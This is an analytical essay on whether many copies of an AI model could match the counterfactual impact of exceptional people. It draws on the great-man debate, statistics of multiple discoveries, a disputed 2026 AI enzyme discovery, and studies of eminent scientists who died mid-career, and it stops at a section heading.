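# Whether AI systems can replicate the impact of exceptionally capable individuals

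## What the question asks

Forecasts of what artificial intelligence will do for science and government often rest on a comparison with outstanding people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a future system as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the possible benefits of AI. How much such a system would achieve depends partly on whether outstanding individuals in history have brought about things that would not have happened without them. If they have, it also depends on whether a large number of AI systems could supply whatever those individuals supplied.

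Amodei's definition begins with the quality of each mind. The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems or write difficult software from scratch, and it works alone on a task for days or weeks. He then adds quantity: the computers that trained the model can afterwards run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either on separate tasks or together. His argument therefore assumes that each system is a genius, and it doesn't address what a million merely competent systems would do. A model might also be superb at solving the problems people give it but mediocre at choosing which problems to work on, and every additional instance would have the same weakness.

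Amodei has returned to the idea several times in 2026. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated the definition and asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, "statesman, or technologist". The definition lists fields like biology, programming and writing, whereas a statesman's achievements depend on a good deal besides skill. *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the country of geniuses as likely if AI's scaling laws (the regularities by which models improve as developers add computing power) hold "for only a year or two longer". By the autumn, Amodei was also describing the present. *We Must Pace the Frontier* said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* said that AI is surpassing human capabilities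 "in domain after domain". This claim is still weaker than the definition, which requires a single system to outdo the best people across most fields and over long stretches of unsupervised work.

### The dispute over great men

The historical half of the question, how much exceptional individuals shape history, was debated long before computers existed. In lectures he gave in 1840 and later published as *On Heroes, Hero-Worship, & the Heroic in History*, the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle held that "The History of the world is but the Biography of great men". His heroes included prophets, poets and men of letters as well as kings, so he meant the influence of ideas as much as that of power. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer thought this unscientific. In *The Study of Sociology* he argued that a great man is a product of the long series of influences that formed his people and their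 social state: "Before he can remake his society, his society must make him."

Spencer's remark is true of everybody, but the fact that a society made Shakespeare doesn't show that it could have replaced him. The American psychologist and philosopher William James made a related objection in *Great Men and their Environment*, a lecture that the *Atlantic Monthly* printed in October 1880. James accepted that every event has an endless chain of causes. But he argued that if a boy kills a sparrow with a stone, the structure of the Milky Way doesn't usefully explain why the sparrow fell. He thought that Spencer's school explained social change by appealing to similarly remote causes.

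James's own account borrowed from Darwin, who had separated the causes that produce a peculiarity in an animal from the causes that preserve it. James argued that social philosophers cannot discover what produces a genius. The environment then adopts or rejects the genius, and if it adopts him, he acts on it like a ferment and turns it in a direction it need not have taken. James asked whether England would have had its imperial ideal if the young Robert Clive, later a conqueror in India, had succeeded when he tried to shoot himself at Madras. He was sure that if Bismarck had died in his cradle, the Germans would still have thought of themselves as a nation of bespectacled scholars. But he did not fully return to Carlyle's view, because he thought some people come too early or too late. Someone like James Watt could have done little in a tribe that had not learned to smelt iron.

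James asked the right kind of question but answered it from conviction. He gave no evidence about which other Prussian might have done what Bismarck did, so a follower of Spencer could simply assert the opposite.

A modern opponent of the great-man view has a similar difficulty. Michael Muthukrishna, a professor of economic psychology at the London School of Economics and New York University, uses the term "collective brain" for the societies, networks and platforms through which people pass on information and learn. He treats the innovator as a single neuron that draws on the whole and adds to it. In *The ‘lone genius’ myth is wrong and it’s holding back your business*, Muthukrishna (2026) grants that individual intelligence plays a part, but he points to discoveries that two people made independently and concludes that if neither Darwin nor Wallace had discovered natural selection, someone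 else would have. He says much the same of the people who lead today's AI companies. The piece is magazine commentary, and in it he also recommends the product of a company that he advises. His main inference goes beyond his examples, because Wallace's independent discovery is good evidence that he could have replaced Darwin but weaker evidence that some unnamed third person could have.

The two sides are also partly talking about different things. James's favourite cases are political, where a decision can commit a country to one course and rule out another. Muthukrishna's best cases are discoveries, such as natural selection, which already existed for anyone to find. Both may well be right about their own examples.

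Muthukrishna argues that language models recombine existing ideas and that people innovate in the same way. If he is right, and if innovation is held back mostly because ideas don't reach the people who could combine them, then AI systems trained on a large part of what humanity has written might bring many of those ideas together. He would still leave the final judgement to people.

### Impact, replacement and delay

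The *counterfactual impact* of a person or an AI system is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that person or system. Estimating it requires working out who or what would have done the work instead (the *replacement*) and how much later the result would have come (the *delay*).

Suppose a researcher finds a treatment in 2000 that saves 1,000 lives a year, and suppose a rival would have found it in 2010. By 2050 the treatment has saved 50,000 people, and an obituary might well credit her with all of them. Her counterfactual impact is ten years' use of the treatment, or 10,000 lives, however brilliant the work was. If the treatment is worth $v$ per year and the delay would have been $d$ years, the impact is simply

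$$\text{impact} = v \times d.$$

Brilliance matters to this sum only if it means the replacement would have arrived later or been worse. If the rival's version would have saved only 900 people a year, 100 fewer than hers, her impact by 2050 also includes those 100 lives a year for the forty years after 2010, or another 4,000 lives. A fuller account would add the later discoveries that build on the treatment, since they also come earlier, and whatever the rival did with the years she saved him.

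The delay is different from the time a discovery lay waiting. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. Biologists had known since the 1980s of the bacterial DNA sequences that gave it its name, which later turned out to be part of an immune system, but it took some 25 years for anyone to see that the system could be used for general gene editing. He reasonably takes gaps like this as a sign that better researchers would have made such discoveries sooner. But the gap doesn't measure how long the world would have waited without the particular people who closed it. By the time someone makes a discovery, even one that took 25 years, the tools and the interest may have built up enough that several groups are close, and one of them might have made it within a year.

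The counterfactual impact of a group can also be much larger than the sum of its members' individual impacts. If two rivals are a month apart, removing either one delays the work by a month at most, while removing both might delay it by twenty years. This effect is extreme for AI because *parallel copies*, which are separate instances of the same AI model running at the same time, are nearly perfect replacements for one another. Switching off one copy in a million would change almost nothing, even if the million together had done something remarkable. For AI, then, the useful comparison is between what happened and what would have happened without any of the copies. Human researchers might have done the work instead, or a competitor's model might have done it a few weeks later.

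### Ability, position and luck

James wrote that societies are changed by people whose genius suits the moment and by people who hold an "accidental position of authority". The philosopher Sidney Hook later drew a similar distinction between people who happen to be present at a historical turning point and people whose abilities help create one. Clive's failed suicide suggests that luck also matters. Most famous careers mix ability, position and luck, and the prospects for copying each of these differ greatly.

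Ability is the most promising candidate. Developers train models to have it, and once one copy can do something, every copy can.

Position is different because other people confer it. A minister can sign a treaty because a state recognises the signature, and an eminent scientist can get a hearing for a strange idea that a student could not. Under Amodei's definition, an AI system can order materials and direct people, but somebody has to pay for the materials and follow the directions. People could give such positions to AI systems or act on their advice. But copying a system does not create more positions, so a million copies of a great statesman would still have only the existing countries to govern.

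Many attempts can sometimes take the place of luck, although nobody can copy a particular accident. If each attempt at a problem has one chance in a thousand of finding the answer, a thousand independent attempts give about a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and three thousand give about 95 percent. Copies of one model may not be independent, because they may all make the same mistakes. In the worst case, a thousand copies are no more likely to succeed than one. Someone or something must also be able to recognise the right answer among the failures, which is easy for a mathematical proof that a computer can check but hard for a foreign policy.

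### Why a few people produce so much

Output in many fields is heavy-tailed, meaning that a small number of people account for a large part of the total. Amodei says this is true of biology. He estimates that the field has perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as genome sequencing, and that together these discoveries arguably drive more than half of its progress. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, so he infers that the discoveries come from skill rather than random search. He thinks that having many more talented and creative researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more.

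Repeated success is hard to explain by chance alone. If one discovery a year fell at random to one of 10,000 equally able researchers, the chance that anyone would make at least two in thirty years would be only about 4 percent. Position is harder to rule out, since a first success brings money, students and equipment that make a second more likely. Amodei partly answers this by saying that the successful projects were often scrappy or began as afterthoughts, without massive funding. This is his judgement as a former biologist, and he gives no count of such projects.

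Even if the concentration of output is entirely due to skill, the few people who produce most of it may still be replaceable. Suppose one laboratory makes every discovery in its field, each time one month before a competitor would have. If it closed, each discovery would arrive one month later. How replaceable someone is depends on how far behind the next person was, and the distribution of output doesn't show this because it counts only who came first.

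Even if someone else would soon have done the same work, it may still have required exceptional ability. Leibniz could replace Newton as the inventor of calculus, but he was also an exceptional mathematician. When the replacement is a peer like this, an AI system might need comparable ability before its copies were of much use. There is reason to think that many middling systems might suffice only if less gifted people would also have succeeded, perhaps by dividing up the problem. If nobody else would have succeeded because the work required rare ability, AI would need to be of very high quality. If the reason was a unique position or luck, even better or more numerous systems might not be able to replicate the person's impact.

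### Quality and quantity

*Quality* means how capable each researcher is, and *quantity* means how many researchers there are. Parallel copies raise quantity and leave quality where it was. A common way to express the effect of quantity is

$$\text{pace of progress} \propto N^{\lambda},$$

where $N$ is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is the *parallelisation exponent*. If λ is 1, a hundred times as many researchers make progress a hundred times as fast. Values below 1 mean diminishing returns. At λ = 0.5 the same hundredfold increase gives a tenfold gain, and at λ = 0.25 it gives a gain of only about 3.2. A million times as many researchers would then speed things up by a factor of about 32. Forecasters of AI progress disagree about the value of λ, and it need not be the same in every field.

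λ can fall below 1 for ordinary reasons. Researchers duplicate each other's work, queue for the same equipment and wait for results they need for the next step. Amodei discusses such limits under "marginal returns to intelligence", and gives the example of an air force that hires more pilots when it has run out of planes. Cells take time to grow, data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and clinical trials have legal requirements. He thinks many of the major discoveries in biology, perhaps most, are independent of one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel, which would favour a high λ. Yet he expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, and is very sceptical of a hundred years' progress in one, because experiments take time and scientists must repeat them with changes. His premise also includes faster thinking, which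 helps with long chains of reasoning in a way that extra copies cannot, but does not speed up biological processes such as ageing in mice.

The formula can also be used to compare quality with quantity. Suppose that one step up in ability makes a group of researchers three times as productive. The group would have to grow by a factor of $3^{1/\lambda}$ to get the same gain from numbers alone, which is 9 if λ is 0.5 and 81 if λ is 0.25. This factor is the *exchange rate* between quality and quantity. Hook once asked, "How many battalions are the equivalent of a Napoleon?" He meant that no number would be enough, because he did not believe that ordinary talents add up to genius. In the formula, some number is always enough as long as λ is above zero. This assumption fails when a problem needs an idea that no researcher at the lower level of ability would ever have.

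## Discoveries made by more than one person

When two people independently make the same discovery, each shows what would have happened without the other. Sociologists of science call such a discovery a *multiple*, and a discovery made by only one person a *singleton*. Natural selection is probably the most famous multiple, and enough letters and drafts survive to work out roughly what the world would have lost without Darwin.

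### Darwin and Wallace

In 1838, two years after returning from his voyage on HMS Beagle, Charles Darwin read Thomas Malthus's essay on population, which argued that people multiply faster than their food supply. Darwin realised that among animals and plants the same pressure would preserve favourable variations and destroy unfavourable ones. He wrote a short sketch of the theory in 1842 and an essay of about 230 pages in 1844, with instructions to his wife to publish it if he died. He then spent eight years mostly studying barnacles. By June 1858 he had drafted about ten chapters of a very long book.

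Alfred Russel Wallace was fourteen years younger than Darwin and made his living collecting and selling specimens. In 1855 he published a paper arguing that each new species appears close in place and time to a similar existing one, but he had no mechanism to explain it. In February 1858, ill with fever in the Moluccas, he too thought of Malthus and found the mechanism. He posted his essay to Darwin, who was appalled. Darwin's friends Charles Lyell and Joseph Hooker arranged a joint reading of Wallace's essay and some of Darwin's unpublished writing at the Linnean Society on 1 July 1858, which attracted little attention. Darwin then put the enormous book aside and wrote a shorter one, *On the Origin of Species*, which came out in November 1859.

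Without Darwin, the idea of natural selection would hardly have been delayed, because Wallace had already written it down and had published in journals before. (He wasn't wholly independent of Darwin, since he had read his account of the *Beagle* voyage.) But there would have been no *Origin of Species*. Wallace stayed in the Malay Archipelago until 1862, and he had neither Darwin's standing nor his two decades of evidence. He didn't publish a full-length treatment of the theory until 1889, although he had no reason to hurry because Darwin's book was already out. His theory also differed from Darwin's in that his 1858 essay doesn't use the analogy with animal breeding on which Darwin built his case, and he later denied that natural selection could explain the human mind.

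In *Darwin Deleted* (2013), the historian Peter Bowler imagines that Darwin drowned on the voyage of the Beagle. Bowler thinks biologists would still have accepted evolution in the later nineteenth century, through other theories of how it works, but that natural selection would have become important only in the twentieth. If he is right, Darwin's absence would have delayed the theory's influence by decades, even though Alfred Russel Wallace had also thought of it.

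Without Wallace, Darwin would probably have finished his enormous book a few years later, so Wallace's counterfactual impact on the theory of natural selection was largely to make Darwin hurry.

William Charles Wells and Patrick Matthew both described something like natural selection before Darwin or Wallace did. Wells did so in a paper on human skin colour that he read in 1813, and Matthew in an appendix to an 1831 book about timber for the navy. This gives some support to Muthukrishna's claim that a third person would have found the idea. But hardly anybody noticed Wells or Matthew, so a third person with the idea might have changed very little.

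### General relativity

General relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, is the usual counterexample. His special theory of relativity was close to being a multiple discovery, because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had most of its equations when he published it in 1905. The general theory took him eight years, from his insight in 1907 that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight to the final equations in November 1915. Few physicists thought gravity needed such a theory, and the main known discrepancy with Newton's theory was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit. Gunnar Nordström had a simpler relativistic theory of gravity by 1913, but it predicted the wrong drift for Mercury.

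The mathematician David Hilbert submitted a paper on the equations of general relativity five days before Einstein submitted his last one, so some accounts treat the theory as a multiple discovery too. But Hilbert had taken up the problem after Einstein lectured on it in Göttingen in the summer of 1915. He could perhaps have replaced Einstein that November, when most of the work was done, but that doesn't mean he could have replaced him in 1907, when Einstein began working on the problem.

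Without Einstein, the world might have waited ten years for general relativity, or fifty; both estimates seem defensible. Leopold Infeld, who worked with Einstein in the 1930s, recalled him agreeing that others would soon have found special relativity but doubting that anyone would yet have found the general theory. Jürgen Renn and other historians, in *The Genesis of General Relativity* (2007), stress how much of the theory came from knowledge that many physicists shared, which makes a shorter wait plausible. In the 1950s and 1960s, Richard Feynman and other particle physicists showed that one can also reach Einstein's equations by treating gravity as a field of particles, much as physicists treat electromagnetism. They knew the answer in advance, so this is weak evidence about how soon others would have found the theory.

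A long delay in discovering general relativity might not have caused a large practical loss. The theory had almost no applications until satellite navigation, and engineers would have noticed that clocks in orbit run fast even if nobody had known why. In the formula $v \times d$, $d$ may be very large for Einstein, but $v$ stayed small for half a century.

### Counting the cases

Single cases like these can support either side, so sociologists began to collect them. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which listed 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. The list came from histories of science and technology and included calculus, oxygen, sunspots and the telephone. They argued that the supply of able people changes little from one generation to the next, so the timing of inventions must depend mainly on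 what a culture already knows.

"Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery" (1961), by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, describes 264 multiples that he and Elinor Barber examined. A multiple is a discovery made independently by more than one person. Of the 264, 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three, 17 involved four, and the remaining 17 involved between five and nine. In about a fifth of the multiples, the discoveries came within a year of each other, but in about a third they were ten years or more apart.

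Merton held that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that singletons are the ones that need special explanation. He argued that many singletons would have been multiples if others had not dropped their work when they saw the result published. One of his examples, which *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts, was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that later scientists made again. Such cases are especially useful because they show directly how much later a discovery would have come without the first person's work. Cavendish established the inverse-square law of electric force in the early 1770s, and Coulomb published it in 1785. He had a version of Ohm's law in 1781, and Ohm published it in 1827.

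In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton proposed that geniuses matter even if others would eventually have made their discoveries, because one genius is equivalent to a considerable number of lesser scientists. His best example was the physicist Lord Kelvin. In about 400 of Kelvin's papers and addresses, Merton found 32 multiples, which Kelvin shared with 30 other scientists. This is an early, rough estimate of how many other scientists it takes to match a genius. Several of the 30, such as Helmholtz and Poincaré, were geniuses themselves, and the count leaves out whatever Kelvin did that nobody repeated. Merton also noted that historians usually don't know how many others tried to make a discovery and failed. Without that information, nobody can say how many scientists of what ability it takes to make a discovery likely within a given time.

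More recent work uses databases instead of lists from history books. Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, looks for pairs of papers that later papers almost always cite together, within the same parenthesis. He has found hundreds of these pairs, which he calls "idea twins". The method finds only cases in which both teams published and later researchers credited both.

"Scooped!", a study by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, identifies races between scientists from records made while the races were still going on. Structural biologists deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which normally keeps them confidential until a paper appears. If two teams deposit the same structure before either has published, neither could have copied the other from the archive. Hill and Stein estimated that the losing team's paper gets about 20 percent fewer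 citations than the winner's and is 18 percent less likely to appear in a leading journal. The losers had already solved the structure, so removing the winner would typically have delayed the structure by months. But the study covers only proteins that had a second team, and structural biologists broadly agree on which proteins are worth solving, whereas Einstein had no rival in the work he was doing in 1907.

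### What chance alone would produce

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that multiples could be largely accidental. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men reaching for a thousand apples on a tree. Some apples attract several hands and others none, although no apple is riper than the rest. If the average number of finders per discovery is $\mu$ and they work independently, the chance that a discovery has exactly $k$ finders follows the Poisson distribution:

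$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^{k}}{k!}.$$

With $\mu = 1$, about 37 percent of possible discoveries have no finder, 37 percent have one and 26 percent have two or more. Merton's counts are surprisingly close to what Price's model predicts for a thousand possible discoveries:

| Independent finders | Merton's count | Expected in 1,000, with a mean of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 368 |
| 1 | not counted | 368 |
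| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

If one person who made a discovery is removed, the chance that nobody else makes it is 37 percent, because the number of other finders is still Poisson with a mean of 1. This is lower than the 58 percent of discoveries made in this model that are singletons (368 out of 632), because a discovery with several finders counts once in the 58 percent but once for each finder in the 37 percent. The thousand possible discoveries have a thousand finders between them, and 368 of those finders are the only person to make their discovery.

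The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested the model on a longer list of 579 multiples, 449 of which had only two finders, and again found that it fitted well. He pointed out that if the state of knowledge made discoveries inevitable, large multiples should be common and singletons rare. One would expect a low mean when many people each have a small chance of success.

The model assumes that every discovery is equally easy to find, but the last row of the table shows that this is false. Seventeen discoveries had five or more finders, while the model predicts about four such discoveries. Some discoveries must have been much easier to find than others, which affects how replaceable their finders were. Suppose half of all possible discoveries have a mean of 1.9 finders and the other half a mean of 0.1. The overall mean is still 1, but when one finder is removed, the chance of losing the discovery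 is 15 percent in the first group and 90 percent in the second. Natural selection could belong to the first group and general relativity to the second, so the two examples don't conflict.

In the model, duplication is also one reason why extra researchers bring diminishing returns. Doubling the number of finders raises the mean number of finders per potential discovery from 1 to 2 and cuts the share of missed discoveries from 37 to 14 percent. The number of discoveries made rises by only 37 percent, because many of the new finders duplicate someone else's discovery. This corresponds to a parallelisation exponent of about 0.45, even with no queues for equipment. In reality each discovery opens up others, so the stock of possible discoveries doesn't run down as it does in Price's model.

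Merton thought that such duplication was useful because a result that several people find is more likely to be true, and scientists are more likely to notice it. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity is the standard example of a neglected result. He published it in 1866, and it had little influence until 1900, when three botanists reported similar results.

### Is it really the same discovery?

Whether a discovery counts as a multiple depends on how broadly it is described. Thomas Kuhn listed twelve people who had grasped essential parts of the idea of energy conservation by about 1850, but he found that for most of the period they were not saying the same thing. Some were concerned with engines, others with physiology or a philosophical belief in the unity of nature, and later physicists saw a single law in their work. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports the complaint that some cases fit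 the label much better than others, and that the idea of multiples does little to explain discoveries made only once.

This objection weakens the counts. It has less force against the counterfactual test, which only requires the replacement to lead to the same later results, not to be identical. One can also ask how much those results would have been delayed or how much worse they would have been. Wallace's version of natural selection differed from Darwin's, and an estimate of Darwin's impact should include that difference.

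A second problem is that the record omits discoveries nobody has made. The 368 in the top row of the table come from the formula, and no historian could check them. If there are many ideas that only one person in a century could have, most of them will still be missing, and the record will make discovery look more inevitable than it is. The abandoned projects Merton described have the opposite effect, making discovery look less inevitable, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

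In 1972, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent questioned whether scientific work is less unique than art. He was responding to the common argument that someone else would have found the structure of DNA without James Watson and Francis Crick, whereas without Shakespeare there would be no *Timon of Athens*. Stent objected that this compares a scientific paper's content with a play's exact words. He argued that nobody else would have written Watson and Crick's paper either, and that other writers have dealt with the themes of *Timon*. He also suggested that without Watson and Crick, the structure might have emerged piecemeal and had less effect.

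Stent is right that the usual comparison is unfair, and the *Origin* is a good example of a scientific work with no substitute. But a discovery is generally easier to replace than a work of art. A piecemeal account of DNA would still have let biologists read genes, because the molecule has the same structure whoever describes it, whereas another play about ingratitude would not replace *Timon* for a reader who wants it.

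### An enzyme system with two discoverers

A recent claim about AI raises the same questions. On 23 September 2026, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had discovered a biological system autonomously, with only high-level direction from scientists. The system, which the company named ART, occurs in very large viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA units. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that software had not already found it because conventional programs sort genes by features that someone has specified beforehand, so an expert still has to look through the results for anything odd.

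About 950 agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks with tools, did this search. They went through more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases in about 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates down to 20, according to Goel (2026) in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*. One agent flagged the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. A 2021 virology paper had already described the enzyme and the non-coding DNA beside it, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and the partner gene as parts of one system.

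Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says that he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts to Claude. He told the Anadolu news agency that the model could access parts of his files and messages, but that he could not say whether it had used his work to reach the result, according to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026). Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART.

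If the two findings were independent, ART is a multiple discovery, and without Claude the world would have learned of it from Mestre. He already had manuscripts in draft, so the wait would probably have been months, or perhaps a year or two. The value of having it sooner is unclear, because nobody yet knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Claude's counterfactual impact has therefore been small so far.

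The independent version would be much stronger evidence of ability, because an agent would have picked out, from thousands of candidates, something that a specialist also thought worth years of study. Comparing 21 hours with four years overstates the agents' advantage, since Mestre's group did much more than spot the pattern. If all 950 agents ran for the full 21 hours, their work also adds up to more than two years for a single agent. Anthropic's scientists chose the enzyme family, and Sabah reported that Mestre also told Anadolu the model was working on a narrow problem with data that experts had already prepared.

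If Mestre's unpublished work did reach the model, Claude's discovery depended on his, and the result is much weaker evidence of what Claude can discover. No public evidence shows that this happened. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show the agent examining raw DNA, and they trace its recognition of the repeats to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA in general. This evidence favours an independent discovery, but it all comes from Anthropic, and it explains how the agent noticed the repeats better than why it judged them important. An outside audit of the training data would be a better test than repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre first uploaded his drafts, since an older model might fail simply because it is weaker.

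A third group may also have been close. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports Amodei's statement that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Kuhn's problem of deciding whether two findings are the same discovery applies here too, but the Stanford work suggests that several groups could have made the discovery, and that if any one of them had not, another soon would have.

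## Leading scientists who died in mid-career

Multiple discoveries are evidence only about work that more than one person did. Economists have studied what happens when a field loses a scientist who may have had no rival, by looking at eminent researchers who died while still running laboratories.

### Why an unexpected death is informative

Scientists who work with stars tend to publish a lot, but this doesn't show that the stars helped them, because a star can choose able collaborators. Productivity may even cause collaboration, as *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) argues. Collaborations that end for ordinary reasons present a similar problem. A star might leave a field because it has run out of good questions, in which case the collaborators' output would have fallen anyway.

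A sudden death usually has nothing to do with the state of the field. This makes it a *natural experiment*, an event outside the researchers' control that separates cause from coincidence almost as a planned experiment would. Comparing collaborators' output before and after the death still isn't enough, since people's productivity changes with age and journals publish more papers every year. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, therefore paired each bereaved collaborator with a collaborator of a star who was still alive. The two had similar publication records and career ages, and had worked with their stars about as often and as recently. The effect of the death is the change in one group relative to the change in the other:

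$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{after}/\text{before (bereaved)}}{\text{after}/\text{before (matched)}} - 1.$$

If the bereaved group's output grew by 10 percent while the matched group's grew by 20 percent, the effect would be 1.10/1.20 − 1, or about −8 percent. A "fall" in these studies is therefore relative to the matched group, and the collaborators may well have published more than before. As a check, Azoulay and colleagues gave the matched group invented dates of death and found an effect of almost exactly zero.

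### What the collaborators lost

The stars came from a list of 10,349 American life scientists, roughly the top 5 percent of the profession, who had distinguished themselves through grants, citations, patents, prizes or membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Of these, 248 died between 1979 and 2003 at the age of 67 or younger while still active in research. Azoulay and his coauthors relied mostly on obituaries to identify and exclude 136 whose colleagues could have anticipated the death, which left 112. The average star died at 57 and had about 47 collaborators on the faculties of American medical schools.

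After the death, the collaborators published about 8 percent less than the comparison group, with each paper weighted by the standing of its journal. Part of this loss was papers they would have written with the star, and without joint papers it was about 5 percent. The loss grew over time, became statistically significant after three or four years, and showed no sign of recovery, so grief is an unlikely explanation. The estimate depended somewhat on the sample. A 2007 draft of *Superstar Extinction* reported a loss of 8 to 18 percent for 137 stars, and a 2008 draft reported 5 to 10 percent for 161.

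A loss of about 5% across 47 collaborators is roughly equivalent to two or three of them stopping work (47 × 0.053 is about 2.5), in addition to the loss of whatever the star would have published. This figure is crude because it treats all the collaborators as equally productive, but it gives some idea of how much a star contributes to other people's output.

Close and recent collaborators lost only slightly more than the others, and the difference could easily be chance. They should have lost the most if the cause had been missing skills in unfinished projects. In any case, the average pair hadn't published together for nine years. Collaborators also lost no more when the star had recently sat on a grant panel of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, which suggests that the cause wasn't stars helping their friends to get grants. This test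 is weak, because only about five of the 112 stars had recently sat on a panel.

Collaborators who worked on problems similar to the star's seemed to lose more. The quarter whose papers shared the most keywords with the star's lost about 17 percent of their output, going by the published coefficients, against 6 or 7 percent for the rest. Collaborators of the most cited stars also lost more, but the size of the star's grants mattered little, and working in the same institution made no clear difference. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas. They call their case for this circumstantial, which seems right, because the differences by keyword and by citation are only borderline significant and collaborators did not come to share a star's interests at random, even though the deaths were close to random.

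### Who entered the field afterwards

Collaborators are a small part of any field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at the scientists in a star's field who had not collaborated with the star. (The title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die.) The study used a larger sample of 452 stars who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61. About half died after a long illness, which weakens the experiment because they could have arranged a succession, but the main results also hold for sudden deaths.

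To define the fields, they took each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life and used an algorithm in PubMed, an online index of medical research, to find other papers on closely related topics. For a 1998 paper on yeast from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, the algorithm returned 72 related articles. The method gave them 3,076 narrow fields, which they compared with 31,142 matched fields of stars who were still alive.

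After the death, output by former collaborators in these fields fell by about 21 percent, not counting the star's own papers. Output by scientists who had never worked with the star rose by about 9 percent. The increase was concentrated in highly cited work. These outsiders published 13 percent more papers between the 75th and 95th percentiles for citations, 26 percent more between the 95th and 99th, and 38 percent more in the top 1 percent. The number of lower-ranked papers showed no clear change.

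Most of the additional authors had published little or nothing in the field before, so they were not the star's old competitors, but many were experienced scientists. They worked on the field's central questions but drew on newer research, mostly from outside the field, and often didn't cite the star. According to Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019), Azoulay thinks the changes were probably not revolutionary and that they resemble the gradual progress that Kuhn called normal science.

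Few of the stars could have kept outsiders away by directly controlling grants or journals. Only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH grant panel in the five years before they died, and another three had edited a journal. But outsiders' output rose by 13 percent after the deaths of the more cited half of the stars, compared with about 4 percent after the deaths of the rest, an increase that could be due to chance. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a dominant figure even if that person does nothing to stop them.

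The star's former collaborators may also have kept people out. Fewer outsiders entered a field after the star's death if these collaborators sat on grant panels, or if the field's researchers mostly worked with one another. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because fields with powerful insiders may differ from other fields in many ways, and several of the differences in entry could be due to chance.

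### A loss to the group and a smaller loss to the field

A star can raise the output of the people nearby and still discourage others from entering the field. Former collaborators wrote only about 11 percent of the papers in the fields that the 2019 study examined, so even a large fall in their output had a small effect on the total:

$$0.11 \times (-20.7\%) + 0.89 \times 8.6\% \approx +5.4\%.$$

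This is close to the overall change that Azoulay and colleagues estimated directly, a rise of 5.2 percent that is hard to distinguish from zero. Other people made up for the collaborators' loss within about five years. But these totals exclude the star's own papers, so a field may still have published less than it would have if the star had lived.

The collaborators' 21 percent fall covers only their papers in the star's own fields, while the 8 percent fall in the earlier study, *Superstar Extinction*, covers everything they published, so the two figures need not conflict. Some collaborators presumably moved to other topics.

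So other scientists did replace the star, at least in the sense of writing papers about the same questions. But the newcomers' total output did not rise, so they gave up work in other fields to do this. AI systems added to a field would not have to abandon research elsewhere, so they could replace the star with less loss to other fields.

It is less clear whether AI systems would bring new ideas. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that when researchers in a field adopt the same methods and assumptions, they confirm one another's findings more often, but this doesn't necessarily make the findings more reliable. The outsiders were useful partly because they had read different things. Copies of a single AI model that had learned the field from the star's papers might behave more like the star's collaborators.

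### Helpful colleagues and familiar ones

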